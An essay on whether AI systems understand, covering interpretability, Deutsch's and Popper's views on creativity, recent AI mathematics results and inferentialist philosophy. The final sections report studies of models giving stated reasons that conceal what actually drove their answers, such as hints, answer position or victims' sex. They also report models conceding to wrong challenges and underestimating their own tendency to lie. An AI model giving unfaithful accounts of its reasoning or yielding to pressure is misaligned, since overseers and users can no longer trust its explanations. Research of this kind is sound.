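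In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, an August 2026 Quanta Magazine podcast episode, Mitchell still emphasized the differences. She describes AI as a form of "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and argues that researchers don't have adequate ways to measure it. She wants them to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, which also can't report how they think. The episode discusses Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out correct answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans succeeded only when his questioner knew the answer, because he was responding to tiny movements that people made without noticing. Giving him harder sums wouldn't have revealed this, just as better exam scores alone won't reveal how a language model gets its answers.

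### How far researchers can see inside

Looking inside a model is harder than the clearest examples suggest. Researchers understand the clock-arithmetic network almost completely, but it has one layer and performs one task. In large models, they can usually trace parts of the mechanism behind a particular answer. Anthropic admits at the start of its collection of papers that "nobody really knows how [these models] work internally". The tools for studying models can also mislead. Beckmann and Queloz cite work by Heap and colleagues, who found that sparse autoencoders can extract seemingly meaningful features even from networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing.

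Two leading research groups have turned away from trying to explain models completely. Nanda, who now heads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, announced in a talk that his team had largely given up trying to fully reverse-engineer models. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) favours simpler methods that researchers can check against a practical goal. His example was Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested, where pushing the model's internal activity in one direction worked better than more elaborate techniques. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change, which Jack Lindsey described in *Interpretability team priorities update*, and turned to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. A full account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while tools that translate internal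 activity into ordinary language were improving. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be its main safeguard.

These limits make positive findings much more informative about understanding than negative ones. If researchers find an internal board, alter it and see the model's moves change to match, they have good evidence that the model uses it. If they look for a representation and don't find it, they may have been looking for the wrong thing, as Li's team was when it used simple probes to look for black and white. Liu and colleagues point out that a probe can find only what somebody has thought to look for. That is a serious handicap if a model has concepts that people lack.

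## Whether machines can create new explanations

Interpretability research can reveal what a model has already learned, but a universal explainer must also create explanations that nobody has taught it. Drawing on Popper's theory of how knowledge grows, Deutsch doubts that training on data can produce a program that does this.

### Guessing and criticizing

Popper held that inquiry starts with a problem rather than observations. Someone notices that two ideas clash, guesses at a solution, and looks for faults in the guess by argument and experiment. A guess that survives usually raises new problems. Observations can rule out a guess but can't supply one, because any set of observations fits many different theories.

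Deutsch thinks even imitation works by guessing and correcting the guesses. A child learning to light a fire sees an adult cut a groove in some wood and gather dry kindling. The child has to guess what each action is for, since someone who copied every movement would also copy irrelevant ones, such as coughing. Most first guesses are wrong, so the child also needs a way to correct them.

Many AI researchers prefer to describe learning as Bayesian updating, in which a reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability and adjusts it according to how well the hypothesis predicted what happened. Suppose an astronomer in the 1880s attributes Mercury's odd motion to an unseen planet with probability 0.7 and to a cloud of dust with probability 0.3. The astronomer then carries out a search that would have a 90% chance of finding the planet if it existed, and finds nothing. The planet's weight drops to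 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 while the dust's stays at 0.3, and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives about 0.19 and 0.81. The astronomer has updated correctly but is now fairly confident of a false explanation. The real cause, curved spacetime, wasn't among the hypotheses, so no observation could have raised its probability. Deutsch concludes that updating can choose among guesses or fine-tune them, but can't come up with a new one.

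### Deutsch on language models

Deutsch likes language models. In an interview for Strange Loop, a podcast by the company Sana, he guessed that they help him write about twice as fast. He said that they are improving in "a great direction", but called it "almost the opposite" of the direction that leads to AGI.

His main complaint is that people set these systems' goals. In his 2019 essay he contrasts an AGI with a chess engine, which programmers improve by confining its attention to moves likely to win. An AGI could learn to win too, but it might decide halfway through a game to play for the most interesting position, or invent a different game. On Strange Loop he compared this to gardening, because gardeners keep revising their idea of what the garden should be as they work.

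Deutsch told an interviewer that a sign of progress towards AGI would be a book or paper, not anything a machine did. It would have to explain what creativity is, and why people had been wrong about it, well enough for someone to write the program. He sees no such theory at the moment and finds this frustrating.

### Whether training rules out creativity

Deutsch is right that data can't supply explanations, but this doesn't rule out training an explainer, because training doesn't deduce theories from data. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to a model's better attempts, so it is a form of variation and selection, the process that Deutsch credits with creating the knowledge in living things. In *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), an interview with Naval, he points out that the ability to fly was nowhere in the pterodactyl's flightless ancestors, so it was new when it evolved.

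He adds that evolution can't do everything an explainer can, because it moves in small random steps and the organism has to survive each one. An aircraft engineer can propose a completely different tailplane in a sentence and criticize it before anyone builds it. Changing the old tailplane bit by bit would probably produce a series of aircraft that couldn't fly. Explanations let people skip those intermediate steps. The contrast is weaker with the training of language models than with genetic mutation, because a model's attempts are whole arguments in words, and one attempt can differ from the next by an entire idea.

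Deutsch's account of human origins weakens his case further. On Strange Loop he said that creativity evolved because it helped people receive culture, by working out what others were doing and why. For hundreds of thousands of years they hardly used it for anything else. If selection for copying other people could produce a universal explainer as a by-product, then training a network to continue other people's writing might do so too. The comparison isn't exact, because a child has only a few examples and so has to guess their purpose, while a network that receives trillions of tokens can often succeed by learning shallower patterns, as the network that predicted orbits without learning about forces did. But evolution produced creativity without a theory of it, so Deutsch can't hold that a theory is indispensable, only that people are unlikely to succeed by luck.

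His point about goals holds despite these objections. Training applies a standard that somebody chose, such as whether a proof is valid or whether a user liked the answer. Criticism in Popper's sense can also apply to the standard, as when a scientist decides that the original question was a bad one.

### Two attempts to build criticism in

In 2022 Antonio Norelli and colleagues tried to build a neural network based on Popper's ideas, in a project they called Explanatory Learning. They invented a small world of coloured shapes in which a hidden rule determined which arrangements were acceptable, similar to the board game Zendo. Each rule was written in a language the system didn't know and had to learn from examples of rules paired with arrangements.

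The system had two parts. One proposed rules that might account for a handful of labelled arrangements, and the other worked out what each rule implied and compared this with the labels. The system then used the rule that fitted best to judge new arrangements. It found more of the hidden rules than networks of similar size that went straight from examples to answers, and it could do better on a hard case by considering more possible rules.

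The experiment shows that separating guesses from criticism can help, even in a small network. But Norelli's team designed the language, so the system could propose only rules that the language allowed. The rules also described regularities, as does the spectator's knowledge that the sawn-in-half assistant always walks away, and nothing in the experiment's world explained why a rule held.

*Error-Centric Intelligence* (Marcus Thomas, 2025) draws on Popper and Deutsch and defines intelligence by the ability to find and correct errors. Thomas distinguishes errors that a system can correct using hypotheses it can already state from errors that it can correct only by finding new ones. The astronomer who believed in an unseen planet could correct its estimated mass and orbit, but couldn't correct the assumption that Newton's law was exact without thinking of another law. Thomas holds that a general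 intelligence must be able to enlarge the set of hypotheses it can state. This requirement is more precise than creativity, but it may be hard to tell whether a system has enlarged the set or only searched a part of it that nobody had looked at.

### How a model disproved the unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a unit square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. In a grid with whole-number coordinates, a point has 12 others at distance 5, reached by the steps (5, 0) and (3, 4) and their versions with the numbers swapped or the signs changed. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those distances into 1 and gives about 6*n* pairs.

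To find better distances, mathematicians treat the point (*a*, *b*) as the complex number *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1. Some prime numbers split into two factors in this system. For example, 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 gives numbers such as (2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i* and (2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) = 8 − *i*, which both have length √65. Each additional prime of this kind doubles the number of choices, but it also lengthens the distance, which requires a bigger grid. The best balance gives *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs of points at the same distance, for some constant *C*. The exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount.

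On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The company had built the model for general reasoning, not specifically for mathematics, and gave it the problem as part of a collection of Erdős problems. The model produced the proof in a single attempt. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) simplified the proof and added their reactions in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*.

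Erdős used more and more primes in a fixed number system, while the model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems, which contain further numbers such as √5. In a suitable system, an ordinary prime splits into *f* pairs of factors instead of one pair, where *f* grows with the size of the system. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^*f* combinations. The simplified proof needs only one prime, for example 101.

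This gain could disappear because some combinations of factors don't correspond to any number in the system, or because the numbers in a large system may be spread too thinly. The model dealt with both problems by using infinite towers of number systems, whose existence Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in the 1960s. As *f* grows, the spread in each dimension of these systems stays within a fixed limit.

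The numbers in such a system form a regular lattice in a space with *f* complex dimensions. The proof takes the lattice points inside a window and projects them onto a plane so that no two land on the same spot. Pairs that differ by one of the special combinations end up one unit apart. There are at most *A*^*f* points and at least *B*^*f* such pairs, where *B* is larger than *A* and neither depends on *f*. If *A* were 1,000 and *B* were 1,100, the number of pairs would be at least the number of points raised to the power log 1,100 / log 1,000, or about 1.014, for every *f*. Erdős had thought a fixed exponent above 1 was impossible.

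The example with the prime 101 gives an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin then improved the exponent in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), and OpenAI reports that his value is 1.014.

### Why people had missed it

The main ingredients of the proof were all in the mathematical literature already, and Alon and colleagues trace them to several earlier papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, calls the construction a natural but highly non-trivial generalization of Erdős's own. He thinks people missed it because a mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, disbelieve the conjecture, have faith in other number systems and know the relevant theory. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number systems. He considered letting their size increase, but found this a "very scary dynamic"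 that often doesn't work out.

Sawin explains that the idea looked unpromising because replacing Erdős's number system with any other fixed one, and then using more and more primes, gives the same main term in the count. A larger system shows no sign of helping until its size grows without limit while the primes stay fixed. A search that kept small improvements would have found none, so this is the kind of gap that Deutsch says only explanatory guesses can cross. The model's written reasoning shows that it tried many constructions before settling on this one, and at one point it wrote that "number fields deserve a closer look".

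Critics may object that the model only recombined what people already knew. Deutsch can't easily use that objection, because he rejects it when people apply it to human creativity. He told Naval that people who say creativity is just mixing things together are wrong only about the word "just". If every idea were merely a recombination of earlier ones, skyscrapers would involve nothing new compared with banging rocks together.

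Melanie Matchett Wood, another contributor to the companion paper, believes that experts like those who studied the proof could have found the counterexample in a similar amount of time. But nobody had a reason to assemble them, since most people thought the conjecture was true. This makes the model's reasoning look less impressive and its choice of direction more so. Arul Shankar goes further and credits current models with "original ingenious ideas".

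Tim Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it. He could imagine a computer trying many constructions and getting lucky, but expected a proof to need a major new idea. To make this comparison more precise, he suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to find it. If the shortest sufficient hint has *k* bits and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2^*k* + *t*, because an expert without the hint could try all 2^*k* possibilities. "Look for a counterexample" is a one-bit hint, though a surprising one in this case. Gowers guesses that the whole disproof needed fairly few bits, but doubts that this will remain true of AI results for long.

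Daniel Litt's opinion had already shifted. He said in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that models had not really succeeded on problems that required creativity, but in the companion paper he calls the disproof the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself.

The disproof also had reach in Deutsch's sense, since its idea helped to settle a different problem. That problem concerns how many different sums and products we get by adding and multiplying the members of a set of numbers in pairs. The numbers 1 to 10 give only 19 sums but 42 products, while 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 give only 19 products but 55 sums. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that any large set must have almost as many different sums or different products as it has pairs. *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), by four mathematicians including Bloom,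 refuted this using techniques related to the model's, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. The version for whole numbers is still open. People made this extension, which is good evidence that the disproof contained an idea and that they had understood it.

### A proof about adding and multiplying

The determinant and the permanent each turn a square table of numbers into one number. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a larger table, the permanent is the sum of all products that use one number from each row and each column. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) gives the example of the table with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9, which has determinant 0 and permanent 450.

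A 20-by-20 table has 20!, or about 2.4 quintillion, such products. A computer can still find its determinant in a few thousand steps, because subtracting a multiple of one row from another simplifies the table, and the extra terms this creates cancel, leaving the determinant unchanged. In the permanent, every sign is plus, so the extra terms don't cancel and this shortcut fails. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no other shortcut exists if a program may only add and multiply. Mathematicians write this as VP ≠ VNP, where VP stands for the formulas that such programs can compute efficiently and VNP for a family that includes those formulas and the permanent.

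An internal version of Claude proved the conjecture in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that Claude also wrote the 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean, while Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. OpenAI published its own proof less than four hours later. According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), mathematicians had previously shown only that the permanent of an *m*-by-*m* table needs about *m*² log *m* steps, hardly more than it takes to read the *m*² entries. The new proofs show that the number of steps outgrows every fixed power of *m*.

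This result is a proof rather than a counterexample, so it is closer to what Gowers had found alarming in May. It also explains why 47 years of attempts to find a quick formula failed. The reach of that explanation is less clear. The science journalist 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that Tom Gur of Cambridge considers the result far beyond earlier techniques and a powerful tool whose scope needs more study. Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks that P versus NP will still require new methods. The theorem is about adding and multiplying, and it doesn't cover programs that manipulate the individual bits of a number, as programs for an ordinary computer can.

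### What a tally of solved problems leaves out

These results are a few of many. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results that solved open problems or made substantial progress on them. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that a single agent produced almost every one from a single prompt. Roman Sauer found his own favourite technique in two of the solutions, on problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he calls the solutions deeply creative, although he had supplied part of the method.

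In the middle of 2025, the big news was that models had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By December 2026, djbinder could describe the leading systems as superhuman at finding solutions to open problems (*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026). AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of such problems in the previous few months.

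Deutsch considers the ability to find problems most important, but counting solved problems doesn't measure it. A system could solve every problem people give it without ever finding one of its own.

A count of theorems doesn't measure explanation either. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, gives an example from Timothy Chow in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson*. Mathematicians use a method called forcing to prove that the usual axioms can't settle certain questions about infinite sets. Chow thought that nobody had yet explained the method well, and called this an unsolved expository problem. AI may leave mathematics with many more such problems, and it may also help to solve them. Sanderson used to expect explaining to remain a human job, but he now thinks models will probably become better at it than most people.

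### Theorems, conjectures and definitions

Sanderson repeats a saying that good mathematicians prove theorems, great ones make conjectures and the greatest come up with definitions. He likens most of AI's successes so far to lightning bolts between two mountains, because they connect fields that people had already built. Building a new mountain would mean finding the concepts that a whole field needs. He made these remarks before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which doesn't seem to have needed new concepts of that kind.

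His main example is the theory of equations. Schoolchildren learn a formula for solving equations with *x*², and by the sixteenth century Italian mathematicians had formulas for *x*³ and *x*⁴, but nobody could find one for *x*⁵. In the 1770s Joseph-Louis Lagrange noticed that the answer depended on symmetry. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the four solutions of an equation with *x*⁴, shuffling the letters in *ab* + *cd* gives only three values: *ab* + *cd*, *ac* + *bd* and *ad* + *bc*. This reduces the equation to an easier one with *x*³. A similar step for *x*⁵ would need an expression in five letters that takes only three or four values, and none exists.

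Niels Henrik Abel proved in the 1820s that no general formula using roots can solve every equation whose highest power is *x*⁵. A scoring system that rewards only solved problems would have given no reward for going further. Évariste Galois, still a teenager, went on to study the symmetries among an equation's solutions to tell which equations can be solved using roots. The equation *x*⁵ = 2 can, for instance, since one solution is the fifth root of 2. Expert reviewers rejected his papers, which were incomplete and hard to follow, and he died after a duel in 1832. Joseph Liouville recognized the value of his notes more than a decade later. Camille Jordan's full treatment of what is now called group theory came out in 1870, about a century after Lagrange's insight. In the twentieth century, physicists used group theory to predict quarks.

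Today's training methods would struggle to reward an idea like Galois's, because a program can check a proof in minutes but can't check whether a concept will be useful in a century. Sanderson suggests rewarding compact ideas that account for a lot. That might help, although compression can also remove the part that explains. People have the same difficulty, since Galois's reviewers also failed to recognize his idea. People eventually saw its value because a few of them thought it was worth pursuing, though they couldn't prove it.

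### Machines that choose what to study

Programs have proposed concepts and conjectures for decades. Douglas Lenat's 1976 program AM started with basic ideas about sets and combined them using rules of thumb about what is interesting. It arrived at prime numbers and at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti produced conjectures about networks that were good enough for leading mathematicians to work on, and Fan Chung proved one in 1988. In the late 1990s Simon Colton's program HR came up with the concept of a number divisible by the number of its divisors, such as 12, which has six. People had already defined such numbers.

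So a machine can pose a problem worth solving. But the programmers had decided what would count as interesting, and none of these concepts changed a field as Galois's did. Current models know far more mathematics, yet companies mostly use them to work through lists of problems. Litt contrasts this with a human mathematician, who picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the unit distance result that "people choose the problems that matter". That describes how the company used its model, and doesn't show that a model couldn't choose problems if asked to. Gowers expects AI to soon become very good at asking interesting questions and formulating definitions.

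In the experimental sciences, machines have already proposed hypotheses within fields that people chose. Adam, a robot that Ross King and colleagues described in 2009, proposed which yeast genes might produce certain enzymes, then planned and ran experiments to test its proposals. In 2025 José Penadés of Imperial College London asked Google's AI co-scientist how some pieces of DNA spread between very different bacteria. Its leading suggestion was that the pieces of DNA borrow tails from various viruses. Penadés's team had already discovered this but had not yet published it. The suggestion is an explanation in Deutsch's sense because it identifies a mechanism. However, the team's earlier papers contained part of the idea, and Penadés had supplied the question.

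### The quantum gravity test

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He said that we know people are general intelligences by "telling their story", and that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations. This seems hard to reconcile with what he said on Strange Loop, where he looked for a theory of creativity rather than for anything a machine did, though perhaps he would accept either.

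No model has met the first part of the test, because nobody has solved quantum gravity. The mathematical results don't show that a solution is close. A computer can check a proof without observing the world, but a theory of quantum gravity could be free of contradictions and still be false, and physicists have very few observations to test it against.

On smaller problems, models have partly met the requirement to explain how they found a solution. An account of the search for the unit distance counterexample, including the failed attempts and the turning point, helped mathematicians understand why the idea worked. Gowers cautions that more may happen behind each written step than the text shows.

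The model has not met the requirement to explain its choice of problem. It worked on unit distances because OpenAI had put the problem on a list. A model could easily write about the beauty of the question, but Deutsch would need evidence that it had considered other problems, preferred this one for reasons of its own and kept working on it without being asked.

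## Whether machines can take part in giving and asking for reasons

Deutsch agreed that a machine could convince him it was a general intelligence by solving quantum gravity and explaining why it chose that problem. Philosophers who follow Wilfrid Sellars hold that giving such reasons is part of understanding as well as evidence of it, because understanding a claim partly consists in being able to justify it and being answerable for it. If they are right, examining a machine's internal workings is not enough to settle whether it understands, because understanding also depends on the machine's role in the practice of giving and asking for reasons.

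### The space of reasons

A thermometer can be perfectly reliable without knowing that the room is warm. In his 1956 essay *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, Sellars argues that a person's report "This is green" expresses knowledge only if she also knows that her reports of this kind are reliable signs of green things in normal conditions. She can then give that as a reason if anyone doubts her. So she can't know by looking that something is green unless she knows many other facts.

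Sellars concludes that when we call a state knowledge, we are placing it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. We are not describing what goes on in someone's head. His view of science is close to Popper's. He thinks science is rational because it is "a self-correcting enterprise" in which people can question any claim, though not all of them at once.

Robert Brandom developed his theory of meaning as inferential role into a game of giving and asking for reasons. *Pragmatism and Inferentialism* (MacFarlane 2009) explains the rules. Each player keeps a score for every other player, listing the claims that player is committed to and marking those they are entitled to. Asserting something commits a speaker to it and to whatever follows from it. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. If Tom says that boysenberries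 are red, Jill also records him as committed to their being coloured. If he has also said that they are blue, she keeps both "red" and "blue" on his list but marks him as entitled to neither.

Speakers start out entitled to what they assert. An appropriate challenge removes that entitlement until they give a supporting reason or defer to someone else who made the claim. If a speaker withdraws a claim, the other players delete it from their lists, along with anything they had listed only because it followed from that claim.

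### Keeping score in one conversation

Piwek, in *Towards a Computational Account of Inferentialist Meaning*, wrote a version of these rules that a computer could follow. In his example, John and Mary talk about a bird called Tweety. John's score changes as follows:

| Move | John's commitments | What he still has to justify |
|---|---|---|
| John asserts that Tweety flies | Tweety flies | Nothing |
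| Mary asks why | Tweety flies | Tweety flies |
| John answers that Tweety is a bird | Tweety flies; Tweety is a bird | Nothing |
| John withdraws his first claim and denies it | Tweety is a bird; Tweety doesn't fly | Nothing |
| Mary asks why | Tweety is a bird; Tweety doesn't fly | Tweety doesn't fly |
| John answers that Tweety is a penguin | Tweety is a bird; Tweety doesn't fly; Tweety is a penguin | Nothing |

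John's first defence succeeds because being a bird is a good reason, though not a conclusive one, to think that Tweety flies. After he changes his mind, he is still committed to the claim that Tweety is a bird, but this no longer supports the claim that Tweety flies, because one of Piwek's rules suspends that inference for penguins. If Mary then asked why he thought Tweety was a penguin, he could say that it looked like one. The other players could sanction John if he left a challenge unanswered or contradicted himself.

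To play well, John has to know which claims support one another and which are incompatible. Piwek's program would need hand-written rules for this, while a language model can make suitable moves on almost any subject. Philosophers disagree about whether making the right moves is enough to take part in giving and asking for reasons.

### Reasons to count machines as players

Popper argued in the 1960s that there can be knowledge without anyone who knows it. He imagined a computer printing books of logarithms that then sit unread in libraries for years. The books contain correct solutions to problems, and perhaps some mistakes, whether or not anyone believes them. People can likewise criticize a machine's theory and build on it. Mathematicians did this with an AI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, without first deciding whether the model had understood its argument.

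On Popper's view, claims made by machines can be part of giving and asking for reasons, but this doesn't make the machine a participant. For example, we don't ask a book of logarithms to defend its entries. A language model can at least reply to a challenge, and some philosophers think this is enough to make it a participant. Marchettoni (2025) argues that an AI system can inhabit the space of reasons if it can give and ask for reasons, and that the complexity of neural networks does not prevent this.

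Language models don't always respond well to challenges. In *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, Piwek (2024) describes challenging two chatbots, both now long out of date, after they had multiplied two large numbers. Google's Gemini always conceded, even when the challenge was clearly wrong, while GPT-4o offered to recompute each time.

Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tested how Claude Sonnet handled a conflict between its commitments. After Claude gave a short answer on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, Muhammad told it to assume an empirical finding that conflicted with one of its premises. Claude stayed coherent and discussed revising its position, but didn't clearly withdraw anything. One answer from one model is weak evidence, but the test is a good one because talking about revising a commitment doesn't change it.

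Coherence is a weaker test because, as *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) points out, a model can avoid contradicting itself by never taking a position. The paper therefore tests two claims separately, that a set of premises supports a conclusion and that it supports the opposite. A model that gives both claims a low probability is consistent, and sometimes right. But if it does this every time, it never takes a position that others could challenge.

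Arai and Tsugawa find something like Brandom's sanctions in the way developers train chatbots. Human raters compare two answers to the same question, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. If the preferred answer scores *a* and the other scores *b*, the penalty during this training is

−ln σ(*a* − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ).

The penalty is 0.31 when the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other answer and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Arai and Tsugawa interpret negative feedback as a sanction that teaches the chatbot which claims it ought to make. They add that models can also rate one another, so such a practice could exist without people. They leave open whether language models use concepts in reasoning as Brandom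 thinks rational beings do.

### Fitting a pattern and following a rule

Thunder regularly comes after lightning, but Sellars thought it absurd to say that they follow a rule. Someone follows a rule only if her knowledge or belief about her circumstances helps bring about what she does. Brandom uses "regularism" for the view that following a rule is just behaving regularly. He objects that it can't distinguish what people do from what they ought to do. If everyone in a village made the same mistake in long division, regularism would imply that the mistake was correct.

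Sambrotta's *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* (2026) defends that article's claim that language models only conform to regularities. Children learn to speak among people who treat what they say as right or wrong and expect them to answer for it. According to the article, models learn which words tend to occur together, so it classes a chatbot's reasons, replies and retractions as "simulations of assertion". Sambrotta suggests the term "degenerate speech acts" for utterances that have the form of assertions although nobody undertakes the commitment. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) similarly describes chatbots as prompting people to keep score without keeping score themselves.

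Sambrotta's description of training fits next-token prediction better than reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for a valid proof however unlikely its wording. The same reasoning would also rule out children as speakers. A neuroscientist could describe a child's learning as changes in the strength of connections between neurons, without mentioning norms, and the child would still be learning to speak. Sambrotta can reply that children become speakers because other people hold them to what they say. But people could start to treat machines this way too, so the question becomes whether it would make sense to do so.

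Brandom's criticism of regularism is a stronger objection to Arai and Tsugawa's argument. Arai and Tsugawa point out that if someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the training data with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably come to believe the false version. Raters could have the same effect by rewarding false answers, so a reward can't make an answer correct. There would be better evidence that a model was responding to reasons if it rejected an answer its raters favoured, explained what was wrong with it, and turned out to be right.

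### Whether a machine can be held to its word

In *If God Looked Into AIs*, Sambrotta (2023) argues that only something people can hold responsible can be a competent language user. Holding someone responsible means being able to correct, praise and blame them so that they act differently in future. Developers can correct a model, but Sambrotta thinks it can't appreciate praise or punishment as such, partly because it can't suffer, so responsibility falls on the people around it. Piwek objects that speakers have to care how others assess what they say, which resembles Haugeland's complaint that computers don't give a damn.

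*Saying More Than They Know* (2026) explains why accountability matters to readers. If a writer calls the evidence settled when it isn't, readers may treat the claim as established and draw further conclusions from it. A person who does this often enough loses credibility with colleagues. A model can overstate the evidence to thousands of readers without facing any such consequence.

One reply is that commitments can be temporary. A stranger who gives a tourist directions has made an assertion even if the two never meet again. Within a conversation, the transcript works as a score, because the user can quote the model's earlier claim and ask whether it still holds. Developers can also give a model a memory that lasts across conversations, but this only stores commitments and doesn't make the model honour them. It is also unclear who the speaker is when the same model holds thousands of conversations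 at once and gives opposite answers in two of them. If the speaker is the model, it has contradicted itself. Treating each conversation as having its own speaker avoids this, but each speaker then disappears when its conversation ends.

Companies are a better precedent, because they make promises, withdraw claims and pay damages without having feelings. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him.

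The Air Canada case shows that people can hold someone to a chatbot's words. In a 2026 commentary, Sambrotta rejects the idea that chatbots assert things on someone else's behalf, because there is usually no identifiable party responsible for the content. Air Canada was such a party, but it is harder to say who is responsible for a general-purpose chatbot's explanation of the tides. The comparison with companies is also limited, because companies respond to penalties through employees who worry about lawsuits and lost jobs. A company can be a responsible speaker without having feelings itself, but that doesn't show that responsibility would work if nobody involved had feelings.

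Daniel Dennett suggested that robots couldn't make credible promises because backup copies would make them practically immortal. Deutsch answers that an AGI would have to share its hardware and other possessions with any running copy, so making copies would be expensive, and that courts could also fine it. More fundamentally, he denies that fear of punishment is the main reason people keep promises, and says that society couldn't function if it were.

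If Deutsch is right, a speaker making a commitment must let its past commitments affect what it does next, but doesn't need to fear punishment. A machine could meet this condition without suffering. People could then check whether the machine kept to a stated principle when that was inconvenient, and whether it openly withdrew any principle it no longer accepted.

### Whether a model's reasons are the real ones

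A model can give a good reason for an answer it reached in some other way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers gave models multiple-choice examples where the right answer always came first. The models then favoured the first option in new questions, but generally justified their choices without mentioning the option's position. Later researchers planted hints in the questions. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 percent of the time.

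Tests like these catch models giving false reasons, but they don't measure how much people can learn from the reasons models normally give. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and had them explain their answers. Other models then guessed how each one would answer about a similar patient whose profile differed in one or two respects. They guessed once without the explanation and once with it.

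The researchers scored each explanation by how much of the possible improvement it produced:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictors' accuracy rose from 80 to 86 percent, for example, the explanation would have added 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30 percent. The actual scores ranged from 11 to 37 percent. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. This suggests a model has some information about its own decisions that an outsider lacks.

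Depending on the model, about 5 to 15 percent of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and hit the men. The sex of the victims appears to have mattered more than the stated principle. Mayne and colleagues don't think models usually hide biases in this way. When models predicted people's incomes, for instance, misleading explanations were more common when the profiles differed in education or occupation, but no more common when they differed in sex or race. That looks more like difficulty describing a complicated judgement than a hidden bias.

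Models do much worse when asked to predict their own behaviour in general. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested 12 models, including three run both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They measured how often each model did things such as lying or abandoning a correct answer under pressure, and asked it to predict those rates from a description of the situation. The predictions were almost unrelated to what the models did, with an average correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

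When the researchers showed the models the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24. It was higher, at 0.28, when they asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general", and higher still, at 0.35, when they predicted a model's behaviour from other models' answers about themselves. Newer and larger models were not clearly better at predicting their own behaviour. The models also described themselves as less prone to harmful behaviour than AI agents in general.

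These results are compatible with Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks were different. Models seem to have some information about a decision they have just made but very little about their general tendencies. Similarly, a doctor may be able to say which symptoms led to a diagnosis but have little idea how often she gives in to insistent patients.

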